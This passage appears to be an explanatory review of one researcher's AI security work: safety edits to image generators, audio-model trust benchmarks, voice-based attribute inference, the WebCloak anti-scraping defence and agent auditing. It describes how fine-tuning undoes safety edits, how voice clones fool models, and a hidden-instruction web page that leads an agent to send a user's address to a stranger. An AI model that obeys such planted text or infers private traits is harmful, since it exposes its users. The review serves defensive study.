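Repeating this 1,500 times should make it hard for the model to relearn explicit images. When the attacker did not retrain the model, I2P and SneakyPrompt attacks succeeded 3% of the time and MMA attacks 1%. Ordinary images were about as good as before, with an FID of 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the original model.

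Patronus resisted attackers who used fewer than 2,000 images and 500 training steps. Beyond that, it began to fail and sometimes produced explicit images. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs 10 times the data and 25 times the computing to overcome it. This would stop a casual user, but 500 steps is a small training job for anyone with a good graphics card. An attacker can also download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no such protection. Patronus would therefore be most useful to a developer who adds it before releasing a new model.

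*Patronus* also says that methods such as SafeGen rely to some extent on predefined prompts. This description is odd because SafeGen trains with a blank prompt, and the two papers have the same first author.

### Would SafeGen work on newer generators?

SafeGen depends on Stable Diffusion 1.4 having separate attention layers for text and for images. In some newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, each part of the image draws on both the text and the rest of the image in the same layer, so there is no image-only layer to edit.

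Part of the idea might still carry over. Some of FLUX.1's layers process text and images together but keep separate weights for each, and a version of SafeGen could change only the image weights. Other layers use the same weights for both, so editing them could also affect how the model responds to harmless prompts. The training would also need a new version of the mosaic loss, because these models don't predict noise in quite the same way.

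Li and colleagues did not test SafeGen on a generator of this kind. Qi and colleagues did test one, FLUX.1, but only with SafeGuider, which reduced the success rate of sexual I2P prompts from 64.55% to 6.44%. They had to retrain part of SafeGuider for one of FLUX.1's two text encoders but did not have to change the image generator. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* also defends on the text side, by training the text encoder to move explicit prompts towards safe ones.

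Defences like these may be easier to transfer to new generators, since those still take a prompt. But they have to recognise unsafe prompts that nobody has thought of yet, which is the difficulty that led Li to work on images. SafeGuider is also separate from the image generator, so a person running FLUX.1 at home could remove it as easily as the old safety filter.

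## Security and privacy of AI agents and audio models

In a January 2026 talk at Hong Kong Baptist University, Li argued that the risks of AI agents come from mismatches at the points where agents interact with the real world, such as a microphone or a web page.

### Three gaps between agents and the world

In the abstract of the talk, Li makes roughly this argument:

1. LLMs have turned AI systems from programs that process information into agents that act, and companies are quickly giving them complex work such as software development.
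2. The abilities of agents have grown much faster than anyone's understanding of how to keep them safe, secure and private in open-ended settings.
3. Agents therefore pose two threats at once. Attackers can fool them, and people can use them to cause harm or deceive others on a large scale.
4. These threats come from fundamental mismatches between agents and the world, which form three gaps.
5. Defences should cover all three gaps and be light enough to deploy.

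The gaps follow the order in which an agent works:

- **Perception gap:** small physical disturbances make an agent's senses unreliable, and the errors spread to whatever it does next.
- **Cognition gap:** the aim of being useful conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy.
- **Execution gap:** general-purpose agents deal insecurely with specialised digital systems, which makes large-scale misuse possible.

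The fourth step is the most open to question. Agents could be easy to fool and easy to misuse for different reasons, and the abstract contains no separate argument that the two problems share a cause. The claim that they do depends on how well the gaps fit real attacks. Li's ultrasound attacks on voice assistants are clear examples of the perception gap, but several of his later papers fit more than one gap.

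### AudioTrust: testing models that listen

Audio language models process sound directly and can respond to how someone speaks as well as what they say. A model might mark down a job applicant for an accent, or give dangerous advice to a caller who sounds panicked. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such problems, built from more than 4,420 recordings. Kai Li is the first author and Xinfeng Li is the corresponding author. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

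The team tested 14 models, nine of them open-source and five closed, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The benchmark has six dimensions:

- **Fairness** covers decisions about loans, jobs and admissions, as well as stereotypes. On a scale where 1 is perfectly fair, the models averaged 0.26 for decisions and 0.33 for stereotypes.
- **Hallucination** tests whether a model notices impossible or contradictory sounds, such as a fire burning underwater. Average scores ranged from 4.9 to 7.4 out of 10. Models were better at spotting broken physical laws than mismatched content, which people usually find easy.
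- **Robustness** covers noise, overlapping voices and deliberate interference. Averages ranged from 5.8 to 7.1 out of 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in four of the six tests.
- **Safety, privacy and authentication** test whether a model refuses harmful requests, protects personal details and rejects impostors.

The table shows average results for the last three, where higher is better.

| Test (%) | Open-source models | Closed models |
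|---|---|---|
| Resisted harmful requests in company settings | 80.3 | 99.5 |
| Refused to reveal private details stated in a recording | 20.1 | 47.7 |
| The same, when told to protect privacy | 44.9 | 97.8 |
| Refused to infer private details from sound | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| The same, when told to protect privacy | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| Rejected impostors who used emotional pressure | 55.3 | 97.2 |
| Rejected cloned voices | 45.0 | 44.9 |

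When told to protect privacy, the closed models almost always refused to repeat details such as a bank account number, but they usually still guessed a speaker's age or ethnicity. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may not recognise such guesses as private information, and the privacy results are good evidence for this cognition gap. It is debatable whether a model should always refuse to guess, since anyone who hears a voice can guess the speaker's age. A stronger reason to refuse is that software can do this to millions of recordings.

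Closed models also lost their advantage when the attacker cloned a voice. GPT-4o mini Audio rejected 86% of the clones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 10.5%. Stricter instructions helped, but a bank would be unwise to rely on any of these models alone to check a caller's identity.

The safety scores are less certain. GPT-4o and another LLM, Qwen3, graded the answers, and the table uses GPT-4o's grades. On harmful requests in company settings, the closed models lead by 19 points under GPT-4o's grades but only 6 under Qwen3's. This gap is hard to reconcile with the team's report that human experts agreed with the automated results more than 97% of the time. The open-source models' scores may also be too high because those models sometimes misheard harmful requests and so couldn't follow them.

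AudioTrust tests models that answer questions about sound, not agents that act on it. It therefore supports Li's claim that perception is unreliable, which is one part of the perception gap, but it doesn't measure how far the resulting errors spread.

### Guessing private facts from a voice

A recording can reveal personal information even when the speaker says nothing private. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer 12 attributes of a speaker, including age, accent, health, income and marital status. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the work for 2026 under a new title, *The Person Behind the Sound* (2026). Li and Wei Dong are its corresponding authors.

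Audio models can hear tone and background noise but reason less well than text-based LLMs. When the team asked one audio model to explain how it had recognised a Scottish accent, it changed its answer to American. The team's system, Gifts, therefore splits the work between two models:

1. The audio model describes the sounds and transcribes the speech. An LLM then suggests what to listen for.
2. The audio model guesses the attribute.
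3. The LLM writes short questions to check the guess, and the audio model answers each one "true", "false" or "uncertain".
4. The LLM decides whether the guess is reasonable. If it isn't, the audio model guesses once more and the LLM picks the better answer.
5. The LLM combines the results from several recordings of the same person.

Gifts had an average accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 76.9% for the best audio model alone. These figures include partial credit for near misses on age or income, and an LLM grades answers about things like personality by how similar they are to the correct one.

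The people in the main dataset are also fictional. Experts chose clips that pointed to particular attributes, and the team combined the clips at random into 80 individuals. This selection may help explain a score of 95.7% on marital status. A second dataset uses 40 characters from American television dramas, whose writers also want the audience to know who the characters are. Ordinary recordings may reveal less about people than the clips in either dataset.

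The team also compared Gifts with 50 people. Gifts scored 89.8% and took 8.2 minutes, while the people scored 67.3% and took 34.7 minutes. The test covered only three of the fictional individuals, so it is weak evidence that Gifts is better than people in general.

Later work provides stronger evidence of the basic risk. *HearSay Benchmark*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues, used more than 22,000 real-world clips with labels based on factual records, and found accuracy as high as 92.89%. *AudioPrivacy* (2026), which covers 1,000 speakers, found that even sounds such as footsteps revealed some attributes.

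Wang and colleagues tried two defences against Gifts. In one, the company that runs the model adds examples with wrong answers to its prompt. This reduced accuracy to 58.3%, but an attacker running an open-source model could leave the examples out. In the other, the speaker masks the recording with white noise and noise made from speech sounds. Accuracy fell to 46.2%, but the noise also stops people from understanding the recording, so it would be no use on a phone call.

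### WebCloak: protecting websites from scraping agents

*WebCloak*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, studies cases in which a malicious user sends a web agent to copy content from an honest site. Most research on the security of web agents instead treats the agent as the victim of a malicious website. Li is the first author and Dong the corresponding author.

The team looked at LLMs that write scraping scripts, crawlers with an LLM built in, and agents that operate a browser. In a small user study, five novices using such tools took between about one and a half and four minutes per site, while five experts writing code by hand took about 31 minutes and did worse. These tools let many more people scrape websites, which was already a problem.

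The pages in the team's benchmark average about 332,000 tokens, the pieces of text an LLM reads. That is more than many models can take in at once. A scraping agent therefore usually starts with ordinary software that simplifies the page by looking for standard labels, such as the "img" tag that marks an image. The LLM then interprets what is left. WebCloak interferes with both stages:

- **Structural obfuscation** replaces the standard labels with random ones that change on every visit, and disguises the addresses of the images. A small script in the visitor's browser restores the images, so that people see the normal page.
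- **The semantic labyrinth** is hidden text around each image that misleads the LLM, for example by calling the image a placeholder or saying that the site forbids copying. One LLM writes the text while another tries to scrape the page, and the first keeps improving it.

The main measure is recall, the share of the target images that an agent extracts. On the full benchmark of 237 pages from 50 websites, the three leading tools had average recalls between 54% and 63% without WebCloak and 0% with it. The drop from 88.7% to 0% reported in the abstract is for 27 pages the team chose because they were especially easy to scrape.

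Attackers who knew how WebCloak worked still extracted at most 1.58% of the images. Randomizing the labels seems to matter a great deal. When the team always used the same substitute label, an attacker who noticed the pattern recovered 52.3%, compared with 0.13% for the same kind of attacker when the labels were random.

WebCloak is meant to stop novices and moderately skilled users, and Li and colleagues accept that a determined expert could work out how to unscramble a page. An agent that works only from screenshots could also see the images, just as a person can. The two agents of this kind that they tested usually got lost after a few steps, but one used Claude 3.5, so the result may not hold for newer agents.

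Writing the defence's hidden text takes about three minutes per page, although a site can do this in advance. The defence also slows page loading. In Chrome on a Mac, a table by Li and colleagues shows a delay of 0.88 seconds before anything appears and 4.52 seconds for the largest item on the page, though they say elsewhere that the largest item was delayed by 0.88 seconds. Most of the 35 people in their user study noticed no problem.

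WebCloak puts some of its misleading text in the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud, so blind visitors could hear that a picture is still loading when it isn't. Tests of loading speed and appearance wouldn't reveal this.

### AgentAuditor: judging what an agent did

AI agents take too many actions for people to check every record. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) aims to make an LLM judge these records as a human expert would. Li is the paper's corresponding author. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it in 2025.

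AgentAuditor first has an LLM label past cases by situation, type of risk and the agent's behaviour. It then picks a varied sample of about a tenth of the cases, and the LLM uses human experts' verdicts to explain why each one was safe or unsafe. For a new case, AgentAuditor gives the LLM the three most similar examples with their explanations.

On R-Judge, an existing benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking agreed with the human labels 81.2% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning without examples lowered this to 77.8%, because the model gave too much weight to unlikely dangers. Agreement was 82.8% with three random examples and 96.1% with three examples similar to the case being judged.

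| Agreement with human labels (%) | AgentAuditor with Gemini 2.0 | Average single human |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| AgentHarm | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| ASSEBench-Security | 93.2 | 94.3 |

The team's own benchmark, ASSEBench, has 2,293 records of agents at work. Luo and colleagues describe the results as human-level, which is fair for these three datasets and this model. Weaker models improved but stayed well below that level. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 55.3% to 75.4% on R-Judge.

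In these tests, the examples came from the same dataset as the new cases, although the team left the examples out of the scoring. A company with a new kind of agent would probably have to label some of its own cases first, and Luo and colleagues found that bad labels make AgentAuditor less useful. All the records in ASSEBench are in English. AgentAuditor works from records of what an agent has already done, so it helps people compare and improve agents but doesn't stop a harmful action as it happens.

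### Access control that depends on context

Ordinary access control systems use fixed rules to decide who may see or do what, allowing or denying each request. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025), Li, Huang and colleagues argue that agents also need to judge how much information to share in a given situation. Li is the first author and Dong Huang is the corresponding author.

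Their proposal, Agent Access Control, adjusts the answer according to the user's identity, the setting, the purpose of the request and any relevant laws or customs. For example, if a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a confidential financial report, the manager gets a detailed version with figures and client names, while the analyst gets an overview without them.

A separate "reasoning engine" would make these decisions, because attackers might manipulate the agent's main LLM. One part would interpret the situation, and another would apply formal rules that people can check. The division is sensible, but the rules would still depend on the first part interpreting the situation correctly. For example, if the analyst falsely claimed to be preparing the board's papers, the first part might accept the claim, and the second would then apply its rules to false information.

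The proposal is also inconsistent about how separate the engine should be. Li and colleagues say it must work independently of the main LLM, but they also suggest building access control into the agent through fine-tuning. That would be faster but would lose some of the protection that separation provides. They report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the idea works better than simpler rules.

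Other researchers have made more concrete proposals. *AC4A* (2026) describes permissions for particular resources, so that an agent can check a calendar in a browser without seeing everything on the page. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, covers systems that check an agent's actions in tools, browsers and operating systems, and systems that restrict where information can go. Li's proposal is closest to the latter, but it relies much more on judging what is appropriate.

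### Do the three gaps explain real attacks?

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel, and a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's home address to a stranger. If the agent obeys, each of Li's gaps accounts for part of the failure. The agent reads text that a person can't see, which resembles the perception gap, though Li defines that gap by physical disturbances. It puts finishing the task above privacy, which fits the cognition gap. It then sends the address through a website or email account, which fits the execution gap.

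The gaps are useful for deciding where to add defences, but they don't single out the main fault, which is that the agent mistakes part of a web page for an instruction from its user. "Mismatch" is still a reasonable description, since a person and the agent interpret the page differently.

WebCloak's hidden text exploits the same fault for a good purpose. If developers train agents to ignore hidden instructions, users will be safer, but this part of WebCloak will probably stop working. The random labels should be less affected because they don't depend on the agent following hidden text.

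An agent might copy every image from a site exactly as its user asked, without being fooled or misunderstanding the request. The execution gap still explains part of the problem, because the site's owner relied on scraping being slow or difficult and the agent made it easy. The cognition gap could also be to blame if the agent put being useful to its user above the owner's rights.

Neither gap explains why the user wanted the images. Li writes that insecure interaction enables large-scale misuse and that agents are powerful enough for people to weaponise. This suggests that mismatches make misuse easy and widespread, while the intention comes from the user. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim in his fourth step, because closing a gap can make misuse harder or more expensive, as WebCloak does, without removing the user's reason for it.

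### Related papers and stated views

Li has also worked on the LLMs behind these systems. He is the sixth of seven authors of Legilimens, the content-moderation paper, and joint first author of Raconteur, which explains shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. EnchTable, a 2026 paper with Li as fourth author, aims to transfer safety training to a model fine-tuned for another purpose. The 2025 survey of LLM agents, with Li as corresponding author, covers countermeasures as well as threats.

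PolyU now lists agentic AI systems and multimodal LLMs as Li's focus. His work still includes audio, and he co-authored *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Li's known views on AI risk come from his papers, his homepage and the abstract of his January talk. On his homepage, Li says that he works to "regulate AI behavior", by which he means technical controls, not legislation. In the access-control paper, which comes closer to public policy, Li and his colleagues say that agents should comply with privacy laws and ethical principles and respect cultural differences, but they don't propose new laws.
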